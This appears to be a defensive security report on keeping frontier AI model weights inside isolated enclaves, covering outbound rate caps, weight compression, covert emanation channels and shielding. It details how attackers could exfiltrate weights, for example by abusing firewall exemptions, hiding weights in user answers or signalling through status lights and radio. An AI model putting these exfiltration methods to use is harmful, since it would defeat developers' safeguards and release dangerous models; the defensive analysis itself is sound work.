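First, β describes accidents, but attackers deliberately look for the weakest point. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* (2023) lists some of the shared points they can use in process plants: operator workstations that can bypass safety-critical parts, laptops that configure both control and safety devices, and accounts with access to both. In an AI cluster, the orchestrator and the administrators' accounts offer similar opportunities. An attacker who takes over one of these causes the shared failure, however unlikely it was to happen by accident.

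Second, an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 63%.

One method that the NRC accepts avoids estimating β. The analyst assumes the shared failure has happened, setting its probability to 1, and calculates how much risk that adds. Full software compromise is the same assumption applied to security. The table shows how much protection each kind of extra layer adds if every layer fails 1% of the time by itself and software can't reach the non-software layer.

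| Protection | All failures independent | A tenth of software failures shared | All software compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five software layers | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Certain to fail |
| Six software layers | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | Certain to fail |
| Five software layers and one non-software layer | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the column for independent failures, both kinds of layer help equally, but in the other two columns only the non-software layer helps. The 1% figure for that layer is also an assumption, and the assessor has to justify it given the possibility of bribery, tampering and breakdowns.

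### Tracing an outbound limit in a firewall

Suppose a developer keeps 2 terabytes of weights in an enclave whose only outbound line runs through a firewall, a device that decides which traffic may pass. An administrator has set a firewall rule that limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second, so stealing the weights would take about six months. The firewall's ports can carry 10 gigabits per second. The inventory of controls lists the rule as "outbound rate limit, 1 Mbit/s".

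Nothing physical holds outgoing data to the firewall's rate limit. The firewall receives each packet into memory, and a program decides whether to send it on, delay it or delete it. The transmitter on the outgoing port could carry ten thousand times as much as the limit allows. Some firewalls apply the limit in a dedicated chip, but the chip usually gets the value of the limit from the firewall's software.

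A firewall that limits the rate of outgoing traffic commonly uses a counter to determine when to hold traffic back. The counter rises at the permitted rate and falls with every byte sent, and when it reaches zero the traffic has to wait. An attacker who controls the firewall can reset the counter. There may also be an easier attack, because administrators often exempt some traffic from the limit, such as backups, and the firewall may identify that traffic by addresses or labels that the sender writes. If so, an attacker who controls only a server inside the enclave can label the weights as a backup.

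Administrators can change the firewall's settings through a web page or a central server that sends rules to all the company's firewalls. The manufacturer can change them through updates. A thief with one administrator's password could raise the limit without finding a flaw in the firewall.

*What happens when it loses power or signal?* An ordinary firewall without power passes no traffic, which is the right outcome here. But some network security devices have a bypass relay that joins the two ports when the power fails, to keep the network up. If this firewall has one, cutting its power removes the limit. After a restart, the firewall also reloads its rules from a stored file, which an attacker may have edited.

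So the control depends on software for at least three of the four questions, and it fails if all the software is compromised. It still works, up to its limit, against a thief who controls only the enclave's servers, provided there are no exemptions to abuse.

The trace eventually reaches a physical limit, the ports' maximum speed of 10 gigabits per second. At that speed, an attacker could copy out the weights in about 27 minutes. The inventory should therefore record 10 gigabits per second as the limit that holds under full compromise, and 1 megabit per second as the limit while the firewall works.

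A second firewall from another manufacturer would protect against a bug in the first, but the limit would still depend on software. If the same central server manages both firewalls, one stolen password is still enough to remove both limits. The equivalent of the reactor's analog duplicate is a slow link after the firewall, built from hardware that cannot carry data faster than the permitted rate. It has to be in series with the firewall, because a thief would ignore a slow link beside a fast one. It must have no settings that anyone can change over a network and no bypass that opens when the power fails. The firewall can stay, since it still helps against weaker attackers, for example by blocking forbidden destinations.

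## Capping the rate at which weights can leave

Because model weights take up terabytes, an outbound line can be fast enough for useful work and still too slow for a thief.

Greenblatt (2024) turned this observation into a proposal in *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising*. The method is to compare the size of the weights with the total output the model's servers will have to send over the model's lifetime. If the total output is smaller, the developer can cap uploads below the size of the weights and still serve its customers, and even an intruder who controls every server can't get a complete copy out. In the version of the post published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, guesses that there is about a 25% chance that the cap would cheaply force thieves to attack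 the building itself, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic already uses a version of this idea. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth, along with systems that block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. The company expects to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed, a goal that still relies on detection.

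Thiergart and colleagues want a cap that works even if nobody notices the theft. Their control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", builds on a NIST control of the same name, whose suggested measures include monitoring traffic and checking its format. They add a physical limit on everything that leaves a Weight Enclave, based on their stated assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Their draft gives no number for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question, so each developer has to calculate its own.

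### How long a theft takes

The time needed to send out a complete copy of the weights is

T = W / (kC)

where W is the size of the weights in bits, k is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and C is the total rate, in bits per second, at which data can leave. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Total outbound rate (C) | No compression (k = 1) | 16-fold compression (k = 16) |
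|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |
| 16 kilobits per second | 32 years | 2 years |

After 16-fold compression, a complete copy of the model takes up 125 gigabytes, so a cap of 1 megabit per second does not prevent its theft over 30 days. The thief could take 324 gigabytes in that time, or about two and a half copies. The cap seemed sufficient earlier because 324 gigabytes is less than the 400 the developer was willing to lose, but that limit was far too high.

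A developer can also start from the time it wants and solve for the cap, C = W / (kT). If an attacker can compress 2 terabytes of weights 16-fold, preventing a full copy from leaving within two years requires a cap of about 16 kilobits per second. Preventing even a fifth of the compressed copy from leaving in that time requires a cap of about 3 kilobits per second.

The developer knows W and can measure C, but k depends on the thief's skill and may rise after the developer installs the cap. The value of k is also easy to misapply because it depends on the precision of the stored weights. Compressing 16-bit weights to one bit per parameter is a 16-fold reduction, but if the developer already stores the weights at 8 bits, W is half as large and reaching one bit per parameter is only an 8-fold reduction. Working in bits per parameter avoids this mistake.

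### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, but seldom by more than about 4-fold, because the compressed model still has to work quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, because he can accept a copy that needs days of repair before it works. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, measured how much further.

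Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and sorts similar groups into clusters. It then replaces each group with a reference to a typical member of its cluster, so the thief needs to send only the references and a short codebook of typical members. Next, it subtracts this approximation from the real weights and compresses the remaining error the same way, up to four times in all. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the approximate weights and trains the model a little more to repair the damage.

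Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open models and tested the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
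| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost very little performance when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, which the paper rounds to 16-fold compression. Repairing it took 1 billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in the original training. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge was in the compressed file.

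The larger model lost 22 points at a milder compression, but it got only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth as much as the smaller one, so the results don't show that bigger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that they are easier. They compressed Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, with little numerical error in the weights. However, they didn't run the full tests on the Llama models, and a small average error doesn't guarantee a capable model.

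The paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression is therefore less well supported than its claim of 16-fold. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop version by Brown and Mazeika, reported at most 16-fold. For planning, 16 seems a reasonable value of k, with 100 as a stress test. At k = 100, 2 terabytes of weights could leave in less than two days under a cap of 1 megabit per second.

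Developers can't do much to lower k. Brown and colleagues retrained a model to make its weights harder to compress, and the gain was only 3–10%. A developer could get the same benefit by lowering the cap by 10%.

The paper also estimates theft times, for a thief who is trying to stay hidden. This thief has broken into the servers of a public AI service and smuggles the weights out inside ordinary answers to 200,000 fake or hijacked accounts, 0.2% of the daily users. One bit in ten of each answer carries stolen data. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. The paper's inputs give the following times:

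| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

What the service sends out matters even more than compression. A single image per user per day shortens the theft about 50-fold.

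These figures are too optimistic for judging a cap because they assume the thief uses only a small fraction of the available bandwidth. All 100 million users' text totals about 280 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could send the uncompressed weights in 1.2 days and the compressed ones in under an hour.

Customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving for a day, but a thief may be able to use most of the line without interrupting them. Ordinary text compresses about tenfold with the right tools, so a thief who controls the machines at both ends of the line could compress the genuine answers, restore them on the far side and use the other nine-tenths of the line for weights. An assessor should therefore assume that the thief can use all of C.

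### Three ways to build a cap

The SL5 draft uses "physical bandwidth limitation" and "hardware-enforced rate limiting" for the same requirement. Vendors could apply either phrase to very different products, some of which would fail if an attacker fully compromised the software.

The most common kind of cap is a setting in a switch, firewall or server. For example, *SNAS* (2026) describes how the data company Snowflake controls traffic from isolated customer programs. A small program in the operating system's kernel looks up the permitted rate in a table and stamps each packet with the earliest time it may leave. This shares a network fairly and efficiently, but an attacker who controls the kernel can remove the cap by changing the table, altering the timestamps or removing the program. As with the firewall rule traced earlier, the only remaining limit is then the port's top speed, even if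 an administrator has set the port to run slower.

A fixed-function limiter is a separate device whose circuits count outgoing bits and block any that exceed the allowance. If nobody can rewrite those circuits by sending bits, the cap rests on hardware logic and holds up to its limit. A soldered connection can fix the allowance, for example, but a number in a memory that the network can reach cannot. The assessor also has to check some less obvious details:

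- *What the device counts.* If it counts only the contents of packets, a thief can send a flood of empty packets with the weights in their address fields.
- *Where its clock comes from.* A limiter that takes its time from the network may allow more bits per second if an attacker speeds up that clock.
- *How large a burst it allows.* Many limiters let unused allowance build up for busy periods. A limiter that saves up to a day's allowance at 1 megabit per second can release 10.8 gigabytes at once, about 9% of the compressed model.
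- *Whether timing carries data.* Suppose the device passes 1,000 packets per second and the thief can choose among 1,000 moments at which to send each one. Each choice conveys about 10 extra bits, or 10 kilobits per second in total. That's only 1% of a 1-megabit cap, and a limiter that releases packets at fixed intervals removes it.

The third way is a link that physically cannot signal any faster. Information theory gives the maximum rate of such a link as

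R = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If a filter on the line passes only frequencies below 100 kilohertz, and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the line can carry at most about 1 megabit per second. A thief who somehow makes the signal another thousand times stronger only doubles the rate. The formula covers every way of using the line, including clever timing, so this kind of cap doesn't depend on the designer having thought of every trick.

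A link with slow equipment may still be capable of much higher speeds, because software selects the speed in most network cards and serial ports, and the cable between them could carry far more. The assessor needs to find the component that limits the rate and confirm that software can't adjust or bypass it. Filters also weaken high frequencies gradually instead of cutting them off sharply, so the rating on the label is not enough, and someone should measure the maximum rate the line can carry with the best equipment available.

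Both kinds of hardware cap benefit from simplicity. One commenter under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that it is easier to make a strong case for a simple limiter on a simple processor than for a modern operating system. This is true, but a simple processor whose program can be updated still counts as a software control. The post recommends putting several independent meters, built by different manufacturing processes, on the outgoing fibre, and using a cable that is too slow for the theft in case all the meters fail. If the software is fully compromised, the cable is the part that qualifies as "holds up to a stated limit".

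### Every way out, for as long as the weights matter

C is the total for every route out of the enclave, which is often much larger than the figure for the main line alone. Backup lines, remote administration links, connections that send logs to another building, and unintended signals such as radio emissions all count. A fast line meant only for incoming data also counts unless it is a data diode, because ordinary network links carry data both ways.

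The total also has to cover every place that holds the same weights, so a site needs its own cap even if each server has one. Ten enclaves capped at 1 megabit per second each have a combined rate of 10 megabits per second, so a thief who takes a different tenth of the model from each can finish in 18.5 days, or 28 hours with 16-fold compression. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, describes an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own 1-megabit-per-second cap and its own route out of the site, the combined rate would be 10 gigabits per second, and the theft would take 27 minutes.

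Stolen pieces also add up over time. At 1 megabit per second, 7.9 terabytes can leave in two years, which is 63 compressed copies of the 2-terabyte model. The total should be counted from when training first produces weights worth stealing until their theft would no longer matter. The 2026 post suggests that newer models may make a stolen one unimportant after about two years. That may be true if a commercial rival steals it, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

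Greenblatt suggested that a developer regularly rearrange the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that fragments copied on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues examined a related scheme and found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement with standard matrix calculations. They recovered a useful version of one layer with only tens of training steps, though recovering a whole model this way was much harder. Software does the rearranging, so an attacker who controls that software can stop it or record each change. The assessor should therefore give this control no credit under full software compromise.

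### What a tight cap costs

A cap also limits the developer. With a tokenizer of about 100,000 possible tokens, each token takes 16 or 17 bits. At 16 bits, a model that produces 100,000 tokens per second needs 1.6 megabits per second, which exceeds the 1-megabit cap. A laboratory that runs its research on AI agents could easily reach that rate, since 2,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second each would produce it.

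The problem is much worse for a large public service, where the assumption behind SC-7(10) doesn't hold. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte. A cap just high enough to serve customers would then let the whole model out in a day, even without compression. A commenter puts both the daily text from one data centre and the size of the weights at 1–10 terabytes, which leads to much the same conclusion.

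The assumption is more realistic for the isolated laboratory the draft describes, because much of the output never needs to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need large volumes of the model's output inside the enclave. They also suggest processing the output there and sending out only what people or other systems need. For example, the enclave could remove the model's reasoning from its answers or combine many results into one. It could also send out a general plan for an experiment and let less capable models outside write the code.

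Moving systems into the enclave weakens security because every program there is another possible way in. The draft therefore calls for as little software in the enclave as possible and bans interactive programming there. But if the cap is assessed on the assumption that all software is compromised, the extra programs don't change the result, so adding them is less risky for a developer with a sound physical cap.

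Compressing the output helps too. The usual method runs a weaker model, whose loss the developer can tolerate, on both sides of the boundary to predict each token. A token given probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so one given a probability of 50% takes one bit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their size in this way, and to 9% with small add-ons that specialise the weaker model in particular subjects. Text about code and technical matters shrank to 10%. Both copies of the weaker model must make exactly the same calculations, and tiny differences between chips can garble the text.

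They also tested a far more extreme method, in which the strong model sends only ten bits by answering ten yes-or-no questions from the weak one. The weak model then solved 23–72% of the problems that only stronger models had got right on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder tests. However, on the easier tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. The method isn't reliable enough to replace ordinary output.

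Keeping some output inside the enclave and compressing the rest can together greatly reduce how much data leaves. If nine-tenths of the 100,000 tokens per second are reasoning that can stay in the enclave, and the rest compresses to 10% of its size, the outgoing data falls to about 1% of the original volume.

| What crosses the boundary | Rate needed | Time to steal 2 terabytes (k = 16) |
|---|---|---|
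| All output, uncompressed | 1.6 megabits per second | 7 days |
| One-tenth of the output, uncompressed | 160 kilobits per second | 72 days |
| One-tenth of the output, compressed | 16 kilobits per second | 2 years |

These rates do not allow for busy periods. If the laboratory needs three times the average rate at its peak, it must either let results wait in a queue or raise the cap, which would cut the time needed to steal the weights from two years to eight months.

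The cap doesn't depend on the software that shortens and compresses the output. An attacker who takes over that software can send weights instead of answers, but only at the permitted rate. The risk is that the output later grows and someone raises the cap to accommodate it. The assessor should record the rate used in the calculation and require a new verdict whenever that rate changes.

### Transfers too large for the cap

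Copying 2 terabytes of weights to another site over a 16-kilobit-per-second line would take 32 years. The SL5 draft therefore confines each Weight Enclave to one building, forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and sends anything too large for the cap on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could rule out training a model across several sites, since the machines normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. The draft's one speculative alternative is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying drives between them.

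Drives sent by courier are also an outbound path. A 20-terabyte drive that leaves every day carries an average of 1.9 gigabits per second, so including it in C would make the cap on the network line look pointless. It's better to give the drives their own verdict, because they depend on different things, namely the encryption and the people who have custody of them.

The assessor should ask where the encryption happens. If an ordinary server in the enclave encrypts the drive, an attacker who controls that server can write the weights unencrypted or use a key of their own. With the accelerators the draft calls for, the host's software never handles readable weights, provided that circuits enforce the separation. But a compromised host can still write extra data to the drive, so somebody has to make sure the drive goes only to the other enclave.

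## Distance, shielding and unintended signals

A cap on the data sent through an outgoing cable can't stop data that leaves some other way. Working computers give off radio waves, light, sound and heat, and malicious software can use any of these to send data. Walls, metal shielding and distance weaken such signals whatever the software does. Whether the signals are weakened enough depends mostly on what the thief wants to steal.

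### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap depends on physics, because no program can send data along a cable that isn't there. A thief in another country can no longer log in and refine an attack by trial and error.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their SL5 network as air-gapped, but it may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Encryption devices protect the data on those cables, so an assessor should classify the links as encryption and use the term "air gap" only where no cable exists.

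Even a true air gap leaves other routes open. People can carry storage media across it, a supplier or intruder can plant altered hardware behind it, and the equipment inside still emits signals.

The best-known malware to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges and came to light in 2010. It got in on portable media. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, note that it put signed, trustworthy-looking code on hardened industrial controllers, and that its makers revised it several times while it was in use. Stuxnet is a good reason to assume full software compromise even on an isolated network.

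Stuxnet is weaker evidence about theft, because it was meant to break machines and didn't have to bring terabytes out. But portable media can carry data out as well as in, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. An air gap doesn't stop an insider with such a drive, so blocking that route depends on searches and guards.

Altered hardware can cross an air gap too. Staat and colleagues cite the pagers and radios that an attacker turned into weapons against Hezbollah in 2024. Their own experiments examine how an attacker could send new instructions to malware already inside an air-gapped system. They found that small embedded devices with no radio can still pick up radio signals through their ordinary wiring. All 14 devices they tested showed some reception, and one received 1,000 bits per second from 20 metres away. None was an AI server, but servers contain many small controllers, so an unshielded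 air gap may not stop an attacker from communicating with malware behind it.

### How fast unintended signals can carry data

An emanation is an unintended signal that working equipment gives off. A thief can pick up these signals during normal operation. A thief who controls the software can also make the equipment signal on purpose, which creates a covert channel, a path that carries data but was not designed for communication.

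Radio waves come from wires whose current changes quickly, such as video cables and the connections to a computer's memory. Light comes from screens, status lights and the infrared lamps on security cameras. Sound comes from speakers, fans, hard disks and power supplies. A processor draws more power and gets hotter when it works harder, so malware can vary its power draw and temperature by changing the workload. The changing current also produces low-frequency magnetic fields, which pass through metal enclosures that block radio.

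These channels differ widely in speed. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares how long each takes to send 256 bits, enough for an encryption key. Radio from a graphics card took less than a second, while heat took between 32 and 256 hours.

Radio can also reach well beyond the room. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPEST-LoRa*, used a video cable to send data to ordinary receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors. They reached 87.5 metres in one configuration and 21.6 kilobits per second in another, and the method worked with the monitor off. A low-cost programmable radio extended the range to 132 metres. A thief might not need to bring a receiver, because companies and cities have already installed LoRa equipment in many places.

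Light can carry data faster still. In *LaserShark* (2021), Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues aimed a laser at the built-in lights of office devices from 25 metres away and got data out at 100 kilobits per second. *xLED* (2017) reports more than 1,000 bits per second from a single status light on a router. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) describes a slower method, in which malware switches the state of USB devices so that an observer can read data from a mouse's light or a phone's charging status.

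The table gives the best published figures and what they would mean for a 256-bit key and for 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights. The highest rate and the greatest distance often come from different tests.

| Signal | Highest rate | Greatest distance | Time for the key | Time for the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio from computer memory | 300 kilobits per second | 137 m | 1 millisecond | 1.7 years | Sun and colleagues |
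| Light, with a laser | 100 kilobits per second | 25 m | 3 milliseconds | 5 years | Kühnapfel and colleagues |
| Radio from a video cable | 21.6 kilobits per second | 132 m | 12 milliseconds | 23 years | Sun and colleagues |
| One router status light | 1,000 bits per second | Line of sight | 0.26 seconds | 507 years | *xLED* |
| Current in mains wiring | 1,000 bits per second | Along the wiring | 0.26 seconds | 507 years | Choi and colleagues |
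| Ultrasound | 166 bits per second | 8 m | 1.5 seconds | 3,100 years | Staat and colleagues |
| Magnetic field from a processor | About 40 bits per second | 1.5 m | 6 seconds | 12,000 years | Park and colleagues |
| USB device state | 1 bit per second | Line of sight | 4 minutes | 507,000 years | Choi and colleagues |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 8 m | 17 minutes | 2 million years | Park and colleagues |
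| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 40 cm | 32 hours | 228 million years | Park and colleagues |

At 1,000 bits per second, an unintended signal would take about 500 years to leak the weights, but only a quarter of a second to leak the key that decrypts a stolen copy. As with an outbound cap, a physical control can protect the weights by a huge margin and still fail to protect the key.

However, some channels in the table are fast enough to leak the weights. After 16-fold compression, they could leak in 39 days at 300 kilobits per second, or in about four months at 100. Using many transmitters at once raises the total rate. A thousand status lights, each sending 1,000 bits per second to a camera that can tell them apart, would leak the compressed weights in 12 days.

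These figures are a poor guide to the most a state could do, since many researchers used cheap equipment and the SL5 attacker is years ahead of published work. On the other hand, most tests involved one computer in a fairly quiet setting, and a hall full of other machines would mask some of the signals. An assessor needs measurements from the actual site.

### Leaks that need no malicious software

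Even the harsh assumption that all software is compromised doesn't cover every risk, because a chip running only correct software still emits signals that depend on the numbers inside it.

In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues used such signals to read weights from the part of a GPU that does most of the arithmetic in large models. They held a probe close to the chip on a small NVIDIA board and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny image-recognition network. They needed about 100,000 recordings on average, and a refined method needed about 10,000 in one example. An earlier attack on a similar board took around 15 million recordings over 10 days, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks.

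Horvath and colleagues also ran a language model with 1 billion parameters on an ordinary graphics card. They detected emissions related to the model's weights and observed leakage from the card at 1 metre through glass. But reading a weight's value is much harder than detecting that the weight affects the signal. They calculate that recovering one weight could mean searching up to 2⁴⁴ possibilities, or about 18 trillion, and a thief would have to repeat that for every weight. They therefore consider it more practical to target a public model that a developer has adapted by changing a small number of weights.

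Attacks that exploit unintended signals have long worked on encryption keys, which are short and which a chip uses repeatedly. A frontier model with a trillion secret weights is much better protected because of its size.

A maliciously altered chip could also leak weights by radio. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) tests a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits by its designer or manufacturer. The Trojan hid one byte of weights in each ordinary Wi-Fi transmission from a device, without disturbing the connection. A second device within Wi-Fi range collected 3,105 bytes per second. The models ranged from 61 kilobytes to 22 megabytes and took between 20 seconds and two hours to leak. The test board was too small to hold an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The experiment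 therefore demonstrates the channel but not a complete theft from a working AI chip.

Frontier weights are about 90,000 times as large as the biggest of those models. Transmitting 2 terabytes at the same rate would take 20 years, or about 15 months after 16-fold compression. The attack also assumed that the whole model was in one chip's memory. A frontier model is spread over many accelerators, so a Trojan in one of them would have access to only part of the model.

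Reception errors also hinder the thief. The largest test model started to lose accuracy when fewer than 1 in 10 million bits were wrong. With a weaker signal, the thief had to collect nine copies of a model and take a majority vote on each bit. Collecting nine copies of the frontier model would take over 180 years, although a better error-correcting method would need far less repetition.

The most important difference may be that the test device was supposed to have a radio. An accelerator in a Weight Enclave has no need for one. Without a radio, this Trojan has no way to send the weights, even if nobody ever discovers it. (A manufacturer that is willing to add a Trojan could also hide a transmitter, which is one reason to shield the rack as well.)

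### What shielding and distance are worth

Shannon's formula, which limits the speed of a filtered cable, applies to leaking signals too:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the leak's maximum data rate, B is its bandwidth, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio at the thief's receiver. If B is 1 megahertz and the signal arrives as strong as the noise, S/N is 1 and C is 1 megabit per second.

Engineers measure shielding in decibels. Every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power tenfold, so 60 decibels cuts it a millionfold. S/N falls to one millionth, and log₂(1.000001) is about 0.0000014. Multiplying by the bandwidth of a million hertz gives a capacity of about 1.4 bits per second.

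| Shielding | Maximum rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 2 terabytes, compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 megabit per second | 0.3 milliseconds | 12 days |
| 30 decibels | 1,440 bits per second | 0.2 seconds | 22 years |
| 60 decibels | 1.4 bits per second | 3 minutes | 22,000 years |
| 100 decibels | 0.00014 bits per second | 3 weeks | 220 million years |

In this example, 60 decibels would be ample for the weights, but even 100 decibels would delay theft of the key by only three weeks. Preventing a thief from collecting half of the key within two years would take nearly 120 decibels.

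The example assumes a modest bandwidth. If a leak is as strong as the noise across a full gigahertz, every rate in the table is a thousand times higher, and 60 decibels of shielding still allow 1,440 bits per second.

Shielding also does much less against a strong transmitter, such as a radio smuggled inside. Suppose its signal is 20 megahertz wide and would reach the thief a million times stronger than the noise. Without shielding, it could carry at most 400 megabits per second. Adding 60 decibels of shielding reduces that to 20 megabits per second, and the thief could still receive the compressed weights in 14 hours. With 100 decibels, the rate drops to 2,900 bits per second and the theft takes 11 years. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether shielded racks must meet a full US government specification or a weaker one. This calculation favours the stricter choice, unless the developer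 is very confident that nobody can bring in a transmitter.

Distance works in much the same way. In free space, doubling the distance spreads the signal over four times the area and weakens it by 6 decibels. A fence that keeps listeners 96 metres away instead of 3 doubles the distance five times, which weakens the signal by 30 decibels. Pipes and cables can carry signals further than open air does, so the real loss may be smaller.

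A fence also can't control how strong the leaked signal is. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes how an attacker can beam radio waves at a device to make it leak more. With a $415 amplifier, the attack recovered speech from audio equipment at 30 metres, compared with 6 metres in the default setup. A shield helps more than a fence here because it weakens both the attacker's beam on the way in and the leaked signal on the way out.

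A fence does not help if the receiver is inside it. Guri (2025) showed in *SmartAttack* that a smartwatch can pick up ultrasonic signals from a nearby computer and could pass the data on over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. The wearer of an infected watch may not know about the malware. Because the receiver may be on someone's wrist, the assessor should calculate the signal strength at the closest place a receiver could be.

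### Shielding a building and keeping it shielded

Protection against emanations is called TEMPEST in the United States and NATO. Thiergart and colleagues take many of their requirements from the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. Everything on the SL5 network must be inside a Red Zone, an enclosure whose floor, walls and ceiling have no gaps. The zone has radio shielding, soundproofing and its own power conditioning, meant to stop anyone from learning about the equipment by analysing the power line. Systems that process the protected models also go in shielded racks.

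Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and any that are required must stay shut and have shielding. A solid wall blocks every optical channel in the earlier table, no matter how many status lights an attacker controls.

Network traffic from a Weight Enclave that leaves the Red Zone must run through a protected distribution system (hardened pipes with alarms). Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. This makes it much harder to tap the cable unnoticed, but it doesn't stop malware from sending data along the cable to a compromised machine at the other end.

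The draft requires all equipment to be wired and bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing from the zone. Staff must physically remove or disable any wireless capability. An assessor should check what "disable" means in practice, because malware can switch a radio back on if an administrator has only turned it off in the settings.

These measures resist software completely and resist neglect rather badly. Each needs its own test, repeated at intervals and after any building work.

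| Measure | How to test it | How it can decay |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded room or rack | Transmit on one side and measure the signal on the other, across the full range of frequencies and around every door, vent and joint | Door seals wear out or collect dirt, metal joints corrode, or someone drills a hole |
| Filtered power | Put a test signal on the wiring inside and measure how much reaches the supply outside | Parts age, earth connections loosen, or an electrician adds a circuit that bypasses the filter |
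| Protected cabling | Inspect the whole route and disturb the pipe to check that the alarm sounds | Building work exposes or hides a section, or someone disconnects a faulty alarm |
| No wireless devices | Search people and equipment, scan for radio signals and open new devices to look for radios | A replacement part contains a radio, or a visitor keeps a watch on |

Adding a single metal cable can weaken a shield, because wire that passes through it picks up signals on the inside and radiates them on the outside, even if the wire only powers a lamp. Each metal cable therefore needs a filter where it enters. Glass fibre is safer because it doesn't conduct electricity, though the hole for it still needs a suitable metal sleeve.

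If a worn door seal reduces a room's shielding from 60 decibels to 30, the leak in the first example above becomes a thousand times faster. The compressed weights would still take 22 years to leak, so the verdict for them may still hold until the next test. If someone props the door open, the time could fall to 12 days. The assessor should record the measured shielding and the test date next to the verdict, and say how much the shielding can drop before the verdict changes.

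Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager may certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification offers meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

Some leaks remain even in a perfectly maintained building. A power filter removes fast changes in current but has to let slow ones through so that the equipment gets the electricity it needs. If malware can make a cluster's power use rise or fall once a minute, and a thief can read the change from outside, a 256-bit key could leak in just over four hours. Large batteries could smooth out such changes, at a cost. Cooling systems raise a similar problem, and the draft leaves open how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones may share.

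At one bit per minute, leaking the weights would take 30 million years, so the assessor can ignore this channel for weights. Channels this slow still matter for keys, but finding and closing all of them is hard, so it makes more sense to store each key in a circuit that no software can read.

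## Hardware logic that software cannot rewrite

A control rests on hardware logic if no instructions that the attacker controls can change the rule it enforces. Many features that manufacturers sell as hardware security fail this test. For example, most server processors contain a circuit called an IOMMU, which limits the parts of memory that each attached device can read. The circuit looks up the permissions in tables that the operating system writes, so an attacker who controls the kernel can edit the tables and change what the circuit enforces.

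Settings that lock are harder to classify. Some chips let software write a setting once after each restart and then freeze it until the next one. Code that runs later cannot change the setting, but an attacker who alters the firmware that runs first and then forces a restart can freeze a different value.

The table lists the main mechanisms from most to least fixed.

| Mechanism | What fixes the rule | What could still change it |
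|---|---|---|
| Data diode | The return path has no transmitter | A person on site with a cable |
| Fixed-function circuit | The layout of the chip | A replacement chip |
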